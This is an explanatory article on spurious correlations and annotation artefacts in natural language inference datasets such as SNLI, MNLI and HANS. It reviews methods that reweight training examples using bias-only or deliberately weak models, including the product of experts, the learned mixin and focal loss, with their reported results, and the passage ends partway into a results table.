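# Spurious correlations in language datasets: what adaptive reweighting fixes, and how far it carries over to text generation

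## How a model can score well without learning the task

A spurious correlation in a training dataset is a link between an input feature and the correct output that holds in the data but isn't enough to determine the output in the task itself. The word "nobody" in the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) is an extreme case. Each SNLI example is a pair of sentences labeled with the logical relation between them, and one of the three labels is "contradiction". In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) counted 2,368 training examples containing "nobody" with that label and 13 with another. The word alone doesn't make two sentences contradict each other, since "Nobody is in the room" follows from "The room is empty". Yet a model that answers "contradiction" whenever the word appears is right on 99.5% of these examples.

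A decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation is a shortcut. A model that uses one can do well on test data from the same source as its training data but fail wherever the correlation doesn't hold. From 2019 on, researchers developed remedies known as adaptive reweighting, which weight each training example according to how well some model does on it. Typically, an example counts for less if a deliberately simple model can solve it. Most of this work concerned classification, where a model picks one label from a short list. Whether the idea also helps models that write free text is a harder question, and the answer depends on what the method needs from the classification setting.

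### The inference task and its authors

In natural language inference (NLI), a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. In one pair from the SNLI dataset, the premise describes several males playing soccer and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport", so the label is entailment. In another, the premise describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd and the hypothesis describes a man on a lonely road, so the label is contradiction.

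The cues in the data come from how people wrote the hypotheses. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used existing photo captions as premises and showed them, without the photos, to about 2,500 crowd workers. For each caption, a worker wrote one alternative caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. This gave 570,152 pairs, balanced across the three labels by design. In the example given to workers, the original caption was "Two dogs are running through a field", and the alternatives were "There are animals outdoors" (definitely true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (definitely false).

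*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used this procedure again for a successor dataset, MultiNLI (or MNLI), with 433,000 pairs. The premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government reports and fiction, and 387 annotators wrote the hypotheses.

Workers who have to write three sentences for each of many captions will look for shortcuts. They can make a caption false by saying that nobody is there or that the people in the photo are asleep, and keep it true by replacing a specific word with a general one. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, called the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. They found that "outdoors" and "animal" were among the words most typical of entailed hypotheses in SNLI,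 and suggested that the worked example in the instructions had primed the workers. "Sleeping" was typical of contradictions, and so was "cat", probably because so many of the photos show dogs. Length was also a cue. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (roughly, words) were neutral, since the usual way to write something possible but unproven is to add a detail.

The labels can still be correct. When Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those pairs. A sentence beginning with "nobody" usually does contradict a caption about people in a park. The problem is how the examples are distributed, so checking them one at a time would not reveal it.

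### Guessing the label from half the input

If the hypotheses contain enough clues to the labels, a classifier should be able to predict the labels without seeing the premises. Two groups tested this in 2018. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that represents a text as a collection of single words and adjacent word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy on the SNLI test set was 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MNLI, it reached 53.9% for genres that also occur in the training data and 52.3% for genres that do not, compared with about 35% for the most frequent label.

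Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural sentence encoder to predict labels from the hypothesis alone and got 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. They also tested it on eight other NLI datasets. The model beat always guessing the most frequent label on six of the ten, with the largest relative gains on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people were asked to write the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets in which people only judged existing pairs, the model just predicted the most frequent label.

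A good hypothesis-only score can reflect legitimate knowledge about the world as well as artefacts. On another dataset, which asks whether the participants in an event have certain properties, the hypothesis-only model reached 86.6% against a baseline of 65.4%. Some of that accuracy comes from knowing that experts are sentient and campaigns are not, which is fair to use in a way that relying on the words "nobody" and "sleeping" is not.

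Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that see both sentences rely on these cues. They split the test sets into pairs that their hypothesis-only fastText classifier had got right ("Easy") and pairs that it had got wrong ("Hard"), and ran three strong NLI models of the time on each part. On SNLI, the three models scored between 92% and 93% on the Easy pairs and between 69% and 73% on the Hard ones. The gap suggests that much of the reported accuracy came from artefacts, though some Hard pairs may be harder inferences. The models were not just reading the hypothesis, however, since a model that behaved exactly like the fastText classifier would have scored zero on the Hard pairs.

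### What the training loss rewards

During training, a classifier assigns a probability to each label, and the cross-entropy loss on example $i$ is $\ell_i = -\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label $y_i$ for the input $x_i$. Standard training adjusts the model to make the average as small as possible:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

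The loss formula has no term for the reason behind a prediction. He He's talk *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022) gives a toy example of six film reviews, in which the three positive reviews end in an exclamation mark and the three negative ones do not. The rules "positive if it recommends the film" and "positive if it ends in an exclamation mark" both fit all six reviews perfectly, so they have the same loss, and further training on those reviews cannot separate them. They differ only on a new review such as "Complete waste of two hours of my time!", which the first rule labels negative and the second labels positive.

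When two rules work equally well in training, which one a network learns depends on the network and the training procedure. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey by Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), describes a simplicity bias in which networks tend to learn the easiest feature first, even where a more complicated one would be more reliable. For example, spotting a word is easier than working out what two sentences imply together.

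Real datasets usually contain a few exceptions, so the two rules do not fit the data quite equally well. The "nobody" counts illustrate how little the exceptions affect the loss. A model that guesses evenly among three labels has a loss of $\log 3$, or about 1.10, on each example. A model that knows only whether "nobody" is present does best on these 2,381 examples by giving contradiction a probability of 0.9945, its actual share, which brings its average loss on them below 0.04. Learning to tell the 13 exceptions apart, or memorising them, can reduce that average by at most the remaining 0.04, and the 2,381 examples make up less than half a per cent of the training set.

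The updates balance at the same point. Each example moves the model's score for "contradiction" up or down in proportion to its error, the difference between the model's probability and the correct value of 1 or 0. At a probability of 0.9945, the 2,368 contradictions push the score up by about 0.0055 each, and the 13 exceptions push it down by 0.9945 each. Both totals are about 13, so the score stays where it is.

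### A test on which the shortcut fails

An ordinary test set has the same correlations as the training set, so it cannot reveal whether a model relies on them. A challenge set can reveal this because it is built so that a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced the best-known challenge set for NLI, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which is designed around word order instead of single words.

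HANS tests for three related shortcuts. A model using the lexical overlap heuristic predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The subsequence heuristic limits this to hypotheses that are unbroken stretches of the premise, and the constituent heuristic to those that are complete grammatical units within it. The MNLI training data favour all three. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 MNLI pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but none in the hypothesis, so a model can account for them with a separate rule about negation and still keep the heuristic.

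HANS has ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it does not. Each template generates 1,000 pairs, for 30,000 in all. One pair of the second kind has the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors". The premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. To avoid other sources of difficulty, HANS uses nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order and, where a construction depends on a particular verb, only verbs that occur in that construction at least 50 times in the MNLI training set. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so an answer of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment.

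McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, a pretrained network that was close to the state of the art at the time. All four were right at least 93% of the time on HANS pairs where the answer is entailment. The table shows their percentage accuracy on the MNLI test set and on HANS pairs where the answer is non-entailment. Guessing would score 50% on those HANS pairs.

| Model | MNLI test | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
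|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention (ignores word order) | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM (reads words in sequence) | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN (reads a parse tree) | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

On pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, BERT scored 0%. People do not fail in this way. Crowd workers who answered simple control questions correctly got 76% on a sample of HANS, with almost the same accuracy on both labels, and three linguists got 97%.

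The failure probably reflects the training data more than the model. Other work had already shown that the same BERT model handles subject-verb agreement, which requires it to distinguish subjects from objects. It very probably had the information but had not learned from MNLI that inference depends on it. Retraining supports this explanation. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8%, BERT's accuracy on HANS rounded to 100% in every category and its MNLI score did not suffer. But the improvement did not fully generalize. When the added pairs included passive sentences whose hypothesis does not follow but left out those whose hypothesis does, BERT scored 0% on the omitted type, apparently because it had replaced one shortcut with another.

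Later work gives a reason to read the HANS figures with some caution. He He's talk reports a 2022 comparison between HANS and a sample of MNLI pairs that also had high word overlap and both labels. On the non-entailment pairs, BERT scored 12.9% in HANS and 82.5% in the MNLI sample. HANS's template sentences contain constructions that are rare in the training data, so a wrong answer may reflect either a shortcut or unfamiliarity, and the score alone does not separate the two. HANS shows that a model can fail badly when word overlap is misleading, but it does not measure how often the model will do so on ordinary text.

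### Minority examples and the weighted loss

The training data do contain some evidence against each shortcut. The examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer are called its minority examples. They include the 13 pairs with "nobody" and no contradiction, and the 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs for which the overlap heuristic is wrong. Whether a pair is a minority example depends on the shortcut, so a pair with "nobody" may be a minority example for that word but a typical one for word overlap.

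Minority examples have little effect on training because each counts for $1/n$ of the average and they are few. The obvious remedy is to let them count for more, by replacing the average with a weighted sum:

$$L_w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i$$

Setting every $w_i$ to $1/n$ gives ordinary training. "Nobody" becomes uninformative about the label if each of the three labels has a third of the total weight among examples with the word. The 13 exceptions together must then weigh twice as much as the 2,368 contradictions, so each exception counts about 364 times as much as a contradiction. This removes the correlation from the weighted data, but training now depends heavily on 13 sentences and on whether their labels are right. Serrano and colleagues also found that models trained on data balanced in this general way stayed biased.

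Setting weights to zero is even riskier. Gururangan and colleagues considered training only on the Hard examples but saw that this would create new artefacts. For example, removing all contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a sign that a hypothesis is not a contradiction.

Choosing the weights is harder than applying the formula, and the methods differ in how they do it. A person who knows the shortcut can set the weights by hand. Adaptive reweighting derives them from a model's behaviour. A closely related method gets a similar effect by training the main model in combination with one that has already learned the shortcut.

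Other responses leave the loss unchanged. One is to change the data, either by adding counterexamples, as in the HANS retraining, or by having people edit existing sentences until the label changes. Another is to rely on pretraining, since models first trained on large amounts of general text tend to make better use of the few minority examples in the task data.

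## Training against a shortcut that is known in advance

*Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) independently introduced methods that take the weights from a model instead of setting them by hand. Both methods first train a bias-only model, a classifier deliberately limited so that it can learn the shortcut and little else. They then train the main model in an ensemble with the bias-only model. The loss depends on the two models' combined prediction, but training updates only the main model. Where the bias-only model already gives the right answer, the main model has little to add. The main model is used alone at test time.

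The approach requires someone to know what kind of shortcut a model is likely to use, and to know it well enough to build a bias-only model of it. They don't need to have seen the challenge set, as they would to retrain on HANS-style pairs. Later methods find the bias-only model automatically, so they don't require the shortcut to be known in advance.

### Building the bias-only model

The simplest way to limit a model is to hide part of the input. He et al. trained one bias-only model on the hypothesis alone, and it scored 61.8% on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI. A second model received both sentences, but only as sums of word vectors, which discard word order. It scored 81.2% on SNLI and 66.1% on MNLI. A third used hand-built features: the words the two sentences share, the words found only in the hypothesis, the proportion of overlap, the presence of "not" or "n't", and the difference in length.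 It scored 76.7% on SNLI and 65.4% on MNLI.

Clark and colleagues built a bias-only model for each of several tasks. For HANS, they used a linear classifier with five word-overlap features, such as whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. For questions about images, the model's only input was the question type, which corresponds to the question's first few words ("What color is").

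A useful bias-only model does well on the training data and badly wherever the shortcut fails. The hand-built classifier meets both conditions, since it classified none of the non-entailment pairs in HANS correctly. The word-vector classifier meets them less clearly. The words of two sentences carry much of their meaning even without their order, so some of its 81.2% on SNLI reflects real information about the task. A main model trained against it may learn to ignore that information too.

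### Example weights and the product of experts

Let $b_k$ be the probability that the bias-only model gives to label $k$ on some example, and $p_k$ the probability from the main model, with $y$ as the correct label. The most direct use of $b$ is as a weight on the loss:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - b_{i,y_i}) \log p_{i,y_i}$$

An example for which the bias-only model gives the right label 0.8 gets a weight of 0.2, and one for which it gives the right label 0.1 gets a weight of 0.9. Clark and colleagues used this reweighting as a baseline. Their main proposal was a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to one:

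$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b)$$

The training loss is then $-\log \hat p_y$. (The same product later served to separate length from quality in models that score chatbot answers.)

The product reweights examples without using explicit weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score for the correct label is $\hat p_y - 1$, compared with $p_y - 1$ in plain training. Suppose the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each of three labels a probability of one third. The product then equals the bias-only model's distribution. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.8 on a typical example and 0.1 on a minority example, the gradients are −0.2 and −0.9. The minority example's gradient is therefore 4.5 times as large, whereas plain training gives both examples a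 gradient of −0.67.

These implicit weights change as the main model learns. If the main model also learns the shortcut and gives a probability of 0.8 to the label the shortcut indicates, the product gives that label 0.97. The gradient on the correct label then shrinks in magnitude to −0.03 where the shortcut is right and grows to −0.98 where it is wrong, which pushes the main model away from the shortcut.

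In plain training on SNLI, the updates for the word "nobody" balance once the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9945. Suppose a bias-only model, which sees only whether "nobody" is present, has learned that probability. When the main model gives each label a third, the product of the two models' predictions is already 0.9945 for contradiction. The updates then cancel, so training doesn't push the main model to associate the word with any label. Weighting examples by $1 - b_y$ is less exact. Each exception counts about 180 times as much as a contradiction, which is half the ratio needed to balance the labels, so contradictions keep about half of the total weight instead of a third.

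He and colleagues arrived at the same formula from another direction. They add the scores of the two models and let the main model fit the residual, the part of the answer that the bias-only model leaves unexplained. Written out, the quantity that training maximizes on each example is

$$\log \hat p_y = \log b_y + \log p_y - \log \sum_k b_k\, p_k$$

The first term is constant because the bias-only model is fixed, and the second is the ordinary training objective. The third term is new. It grows as the two models' distributions overlap less, so it penalizes agreement with the bias-only model. When the bias-only model spreads its probability evenly, training on that example is the same as plain training. When it gives the right label a probability of 1, the gradient is zero and the main model learns nothing from that example.

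### The independence assumption

Why should the main model end up with the right predictions and not just different ones? Clark and colleagues give a probabilistic argument. Divide the input $x$ into the shortcut features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$, and assume that the two are independent once the label $c$ is fixed. Bayes' rule then gives

$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\, p(x^b \mid c) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\, \frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}$$

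The factor on the left, $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, is a prediction that doesn't use the shortcut. Nobody can train a model for it directly, because there is usually no way to remove something like word overlap from a pair of sentences and keep the rest. But the bias-only model provides $p(c \mid x^b)$, so if the product of the two models fits the data, the main model should approximate $p(c \mid x^{-b})$. Clark and colleagues leave out $p(c)$, which is harmless for MNLI because its labels are equally common.

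The assumption is often too strong, because it fails whenever the rest of the input indicates how reliable the shortcut is. In MNLI, for example, a negation in the premise marks many of the exceptions to the word-overlap rule. The main model can use that negation to predict when the bias-only model will be wrong, and adjust its own output to cancel the error. This makes the product of the two models accurate during training, but at test time the main model runs alone and still makes the adjustment.

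Clark and colleagues' answer is the learned mixin, in which the main model also sets how far to trust the bias-only model on each example:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x) \log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{v \cdot h(x)}\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer and $v$ is a vector that it learns along with its other parameters. The function keeps $g$ positive, so the main model cannot reverse the bias-only model's predictions. Setting $g = 1$ gives the ordinary product.

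Unfortunately, this opens a loophole. At $g = 0$ the bias-only model drops out of the loss, and the main model is free to learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues found that this does happen. They therefore added a penalty to the loss:

$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big), \qquad H(z) = -\sum_j z_j \log z_j$$

$H$ is the entropy of the bias-only model's contribution after scaling by $g$. It is highest when that contribution is uniform, as it is at $g = 0$, so the penalty pushes $g$ up. Choosing the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, turned out to be the weak point of the method.

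### Tests with planted shortcuts

To see when each variant works, Clark and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to MNLI. In each case, they put a token ("0", "1" or "2", one for each label) before the hypothesis and gave the bias-only model just that token as input. In the out-of-domain test set, the token is random.

In the "Indicator" version, the token matches the correct label 80% of the time. In "Excluder", it matches only 3% of the time, so it usually rules a label out. "Dependent" deliberately breaks the independence assumption. In 80% of its examples, the token matches the label with 90% probability and the hypothesis ends in "0". In the other 20%, the token is random and the hypothesis ends in "1". Only the main model receives this ending as input.

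The table gives percentage accuracy on the test sets with random tokens. The last row is an upper bound from a model whose training data also had random tokens.

| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.4 | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| Reweighted | 75.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 | 77.3 | 71.9 |
| Learned mixin | 76.3 | 77.8 | 75.8 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 76.8 | 77.9 | 75.8 |
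| Random tokens in training | 78.9 | 78.9 | 78.9 |

Reweighting fails on Excluder because it gives almost every example the same weight. Once the token has ruled out one label, the bias-only model splits its probability between the other two, so the right label gets about 0.5 on nearly every example. A single weight per example cannot account for a shortcut that rules out only one of the two wrong labels. The product handles this because it adjusts each label separately. With an untrained main model, it pushes the score of the ruled-out label down by only 0.03 and that of the remaining wrong label by about 0.49. The main model thus learns to choose between the two remaining labels and learns very little about the token. Clark and colleagues conclude that reweighting in general needs at least a few examples free of the shortcut.

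On Dependent, the product overcorrects. When the hypothesis ends in "1", the token is random, so an unbiased model would give the label it indicates an average probability of 33%. The product-trained model gave that label 22.5%, because it had learned to subtract the bias-only model's expected error on these examples. The learned mixin avoided this by setting $g$ to 0.00 on these examples and to about 1.9 on the others, and it gave the indicated label 34.5%.

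In all of these tests, the bias-only model is given the exact shortcut. He et al. tested a case where it is not. They put a label word and "and" in front of each SNLI hypothesis. The word was the correct label in a chosen share of the training examples and a random label in the rest. Their bias-only model was the ordinary hypothesis-only model, which could find the planted word but also learned from everything else in the hypothesis. When the share was 90%, plain models lost about 20 points on a test set with random label words, while the debiased models lost at most about 5. When the share is 100%, the method fails. The bias-only model is then always right, so the gradient is zero throughout training and the main model stays at chance. No reweighting can help without exceptions to upweight, so the only remedy is different data.

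### BERT on the word-overlap shortcut

HANS is a harder test because its shortcut occurs naturally. Clark and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI against their word-overlap classifier. The table shows percentage accuracy, and the HANS columns are averages over eight runs. The last two columns average accuracy across the three HANS heuristics, one for pairs where the answer is entailment and the other for pairs where it is not.

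| Training | MNLI | HANS | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 84.2 | 62.4 | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Reweighted | 83.5 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Learned mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 84.0 | 66.2 | 96.1 | 36.2 |

Reweighting, the simplest method, performed best here. But the overall scores don't show that the product raised accuracy on non-entailment pairs by 45 points and lowered it on entailment pairs by 34. On the lexical overlap templates, the product-trained BERT recognized only 54% of the true entailments, little better than chance. Part of the apparent improvement in inference therefore comes from a greater tendency to answer "no". That tendency can't explain all of it, because switching answers from "yes" to "no" at random would have lowered the average.

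Small differences between the methods in this table mean little, because Clark and colleagues saw large variation from run to run and suspected that the ensembles made it worse. No method gained more than about three points on HANS when a weaker, non-pretrained model replaced BERT.

He and colleagues report F1 on HANS instead of accuracy. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a class's pairs that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. BERT's F1 on the non-entailment class, averaged over the three heuristics, was 48.1 when they trained it against the hypothesis-only model, 48.3 against the word-vector model and 57.7 against the hand-built one. Results were better the closer the bias-only model was to the shortcut under test. Performance on the entailment class did not get worse in these experiments.

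The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In the 2022 talk, plain BERT scores 36.4, so the gain is 21 points. In the 2019 paper, plain BERT scores 7.8, 0.4 and 11.9 on the three heuristics, an average of 6.7, while the debiased scores match the talk. The higher baseline is probably fairer, since Clark and colleagues' plain BERT would score roughly 38 when converted to the same measure.

Some of the improvement from 2019 may have come from longer training. He and colleagues trained plain BERT for four passes through the data and the debiased versions for eight, because the debiased versions converged slowly. In a talk, He described later experiments in which accuracy on HANS kept rising after accuracy on MNLI had levelled off, and in which pretrained models trained for longer did better than the debiasing method.

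Results were weaker on a further set of tests, which append irrelevant phrases such as "false is not true" to MNLI sentences. This adds a negation word and reduces the share of overlapping words. On entailed pairs with the added negation, plain BERT had an F1 of 2.4, and the best debiased version reached only 17.9. The phrases also make the sentences look odd, which may confuse a model for reasons other than the shortcut.

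### Answering questions from text and images

Clark and colleagues also tried the methods on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which a model answers each question by selecting a span of text from a given passage. Models tend to rely on the sentence that shares the most words with the question. Adversarial SQuAD exploits this by adding a distractor sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. The bias-only model here scored each sentence by its word overlap with the question, giving more weight to rare words.

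On the main adversarial test set, the plain model had an F1 of 42.5, which here measures how well the marked words match the correct answer. The product raised it to 47.2, and the learned mixin with its penalty raised it to 51.8. Both scored lower than the plain model on ordinary SQuAD, with 78.6 for the product and 75.9 for the penalized mixin, against 80.6. Without the penalty, the mixin scored 42.3 on the adversarial set. Its $g$ averaged 0.13, so the bias-only model had little influence. The penalty raised that average to 5.16.

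Reweighting made no difference on SQuAD (41.6), probably for the same reason as on Excluder. The model has to pick the exact words where the answer starts and ends, but the bias-only model gives every word in a sentence the same score. Even if the bias-only model is certain of the right sentence, the correct word in a twenty-word sentence gets a probability of 0.05, so the example keeps 95% of its weight.

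The question-answering gains need two qualifications. The bias-only model behind these figures ignored pronouns and numbers, because Clark and colleagues knew that the distractor sentences never repeat those from the question. With a version that didn't use this knowledge, the product reached 44.4 and the penalized mixin 48.3. More seriously, they chose the strength of the entropy penalty by looking at test-set scores, because they had no other data on which the shortcut fails. They acknowledge this as an important caveat. The chosen values range from 0.005 to 2.0, a factor of 400, so there is no obvious default for a new task. The penalized mixin's results show what the method can do with the right setting, which someone without the test set would have to guess.

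The unpenalized mixin has no such problem, and it did very well on VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images whose typical answers differ between training and test. For example, the most common answer to "What sport..." is tennis in one and skiing in the other. Plain training scored 39.2%, reweighting 40.1%, the product 39.9% and the learned mixin 48.7%, or 52.1% with the tuned penalty. The usual answer to "How many...?" in training is 2. The mixin set $g$ to 5.61 for a training question about the number of animals, where 2 was correct, and to 0.17 for one about birds, where the answer was 17. Varying $g$ in this way seems to help when a shortcut is good for some inputs and useless for others.

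### What the main model no longer learns

Almost every debiased model lost some accuracy on ordinary test data. Some loss is appropriate, since the shortcut helps on that data, but the main model also loses training signal. Clark and colleagues point out that the ensemble is already nearly right on any example the bias-only model solves, so the main model learns little from it. Ideally, the main model would have to solve those examples without the shortcut, but the product only removes the reward for using the shortcut and doesn't reward solving them another way.

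When He et al. trained against the word-vector model, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.8% to 84.7%, and the Decomposable Attention model's fell from 85.3% to 62.6%. The Decomposable Attention model can do little more than compare words, and the bias-only model had already captured most of what can be predicted from words alone. BERT could use other information. The method thus works best when the main model is much more capable than the bias-only model.

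Deleting examples outright works far worse. He and colleagues also removed every training example that the bias-only model got right and trained normally on the rest. With the word-vector model as the filter, BERT's accuracy on SNLI dropped to 35.8%, about the same as always choosing the most frequent label. The weaker models fell well below that, probably because the deletion had created new artefacts of the kind Gururangan and colleagues foresaw.

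### Joint training and several shortcuts at once

Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, merged the two stages. They train the bias-only model and the main model at the same time, and keep the bias-only model's loss from changing any parts that the two share. They also generalized the example weights. Their debiased focal loss is

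$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - b_{i,y_i})^{\gamma} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is Clark and colleagues' reweighting, and larger values reduce the weight of solved examples further. At the default of $\gamma = 2$, the weight of an example whose correct label has probability 0.8 falls from 0.2 to 0.04. This can overcorrect, as in the "nobody" case, where contradictions would keep about half a per cent of the total weight and "nobody" would become evidence against contradiction.

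On HANS, averaged over four runs, plain BERT scored 61.9% with a standard deviation of 1.9. The product reached 66.3% and the focal loss 69.3%, both with much smaller deviations, so the gains are larger than the variation between runs. In fact verification, a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, and it can often guess from the claim alone. On a test set that pairs each claim with evidence for different labels, the product raised BERT from 56.5% to 66.3% without loss on the ordinary development set. An earlier method with fixed weights, computed from word statistics, had reached 61.6%.

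*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) adds only weak evidence to this line of work. It reports that debiasing on SNLI lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points (from 89.3% to 89.1%) and cut agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.85% to 45.0%. Despite the title, the method is a form of reweighting. It divides each example's loss by a power of the bias-only model's confidence in its top label, whether or not that label is correct. An example with "nobody" that isn't a contradiction would therefore get the same low weight as the contradictions, so the correlation would remain. The agreement figures are also hard to interpret. A perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model exactly as often as the hypothesis-only model is right, and the paper gives that accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The paper also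 labels its comparison of debiasing strengths as simulated and includes no established challenge set such as HANS.

A model can rely less on a shortcut and still retain the information behind it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that debiasing made a model's errors less similar to those of the bias-only model. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) later re-implemented their focal loss and concluded that debiasing makes information about the bias easier to extract from the model.

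The protection also extends only to the shortcut that the bias-only model captures. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained BERT against a hypothesis-only model, it improved by 1.7 points on hard MNLI examples but scored 60.4% on HANS, slightly below plain training. HANS tests for a different shortcut, word overlap, which the hypothesis-only model doesn't capture. Multiplying in a bias-only model for each shortcut raised scores by 1.1 points on the hard examples and 6.2 on HANS. The method can therefore cover several shortcuts at once, but only if someone has identified them all beforehand.

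## Training against a shortcut nobody has named

From 2020 on, several groups replaced the hand-designed bias-only model with an ordinary model that they kept weak, for example by training it on very little data or giving it few parameters. This model receives the full input, so nobody has to know in advance which cue it will use. The approach assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task, so a weak model learns little besides the shortcuts. If so, the examples it gets right with high confidence are mostly ones a shortcut can solve.

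### Evidence that shortcuts come first

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, tested the assumption with a planted shortcut. They put a digit in front of the hypothesis in 30% of the MNLI training pairs and varied the share of those pairs in which the digit matched the correct label, from 60% to 90%. Within 10,000 training steps, BERT's accuracy reached 100% on test pairs where the digit matched the label and fell to almost 0% on pairs where it didn't. The pattern was clearer the more often the digit matched in training.

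Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a condition for this order of learning. Let $m$ be the share of training examples that follow the shortcut, $\beta_s$ the strength of the shortcut feature and $\beta_c$ the strength of the features that define the task. In their model, the network learns the shortcut faster at the start if

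$$\beta_s\,(2m - 1) > \beta_c$$

The factor $2m-1$ is the share of examples that follow the shortcut minus the share that contradict it. The shortcut feature has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the task features if 95% of examples follow the shortcut, and five times as strong if 60% do.

When the condition holds, there is a period early in training when the expected loss is below $\log 2$ (the loss of an even guess between two labels) on every example that follows the shortcut and above it on every minority example. The loss would then separate the two kinds of example perfectly. The proof assumes simplified data and a network that behaves almost like a linear model. Nobody knows the two strengths for real text, so the condition helps explain why networks learn shortcuts first, but we can't use it to predict which datasets the method will work on.

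### A model trained on 2,000 examples

Utama and colleagues made a weak model for MNLI by training a copy of BERT on 2,000 random training pairs for three passes. They ran this "shallow" model on the remaining pairs and used its probabilities in place of the bias-only model's, both for reweighting and in a product of experts.

The repeated passes make the shallow model confident, and the weights depend on its confidence. After a single pass over 5,000 pairs, most of its predictions had a probability of around 0.4, barely better than chance among three labels. Nearly all examples would then get similar weights. Utama and colleagues chose the sample size and the number of passes using two rules that require only training data. The shallow model should get 60–70% of unseen training pairs right, and more than 90% of its predictions should have a probability above 0.9.

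A shallow model may capture several shortcuts at once, so it takes weight away from more examples than a hand-designed one would. To recover some of that training signal, Utama and colleagues gradually flatten its probabilities $b_k$ during training, which they call annealing:

$$b_k^{(t)} = \frac{b_k^{\,s_t}}{\sum_j b_j^{\,s_t}}, \qquad s_t = 1 - (1 - a)\,\frac{t}{T}$$

Here $t$ is the current training step, $T$ is the last one, and $a$ is the final value of the exponent, which they set to 0.8. If the correct label starts with a probability of 0.95 and the other two labels share the rest equally, its probability ends at about 0.90, so reweighting gives the example a weight of about 0.10 instead of 0.05.

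They also tried a third loss, confidence regularization. A teacher model trains normally on the whole dataset, and the main model learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Where the shallow model is confidently right, the method first flattens those probabilities. The main model still learns which label is correct, but it no longer gains from being nearly certain about it.

The table compares percentage accuracy for the annealed versions with earlier results from bias-only models designed around word overlap. Plain BERT scored 84.5% on MNLI and 61.5% on HANS.

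| Training | MNLI, overlap model | HANS, overlap model | MNLI, shallow model | HANS, shallow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 83.5 | 69.2 | 82.3 | 69.7 |
| Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 | 81.9 | 66.8 |
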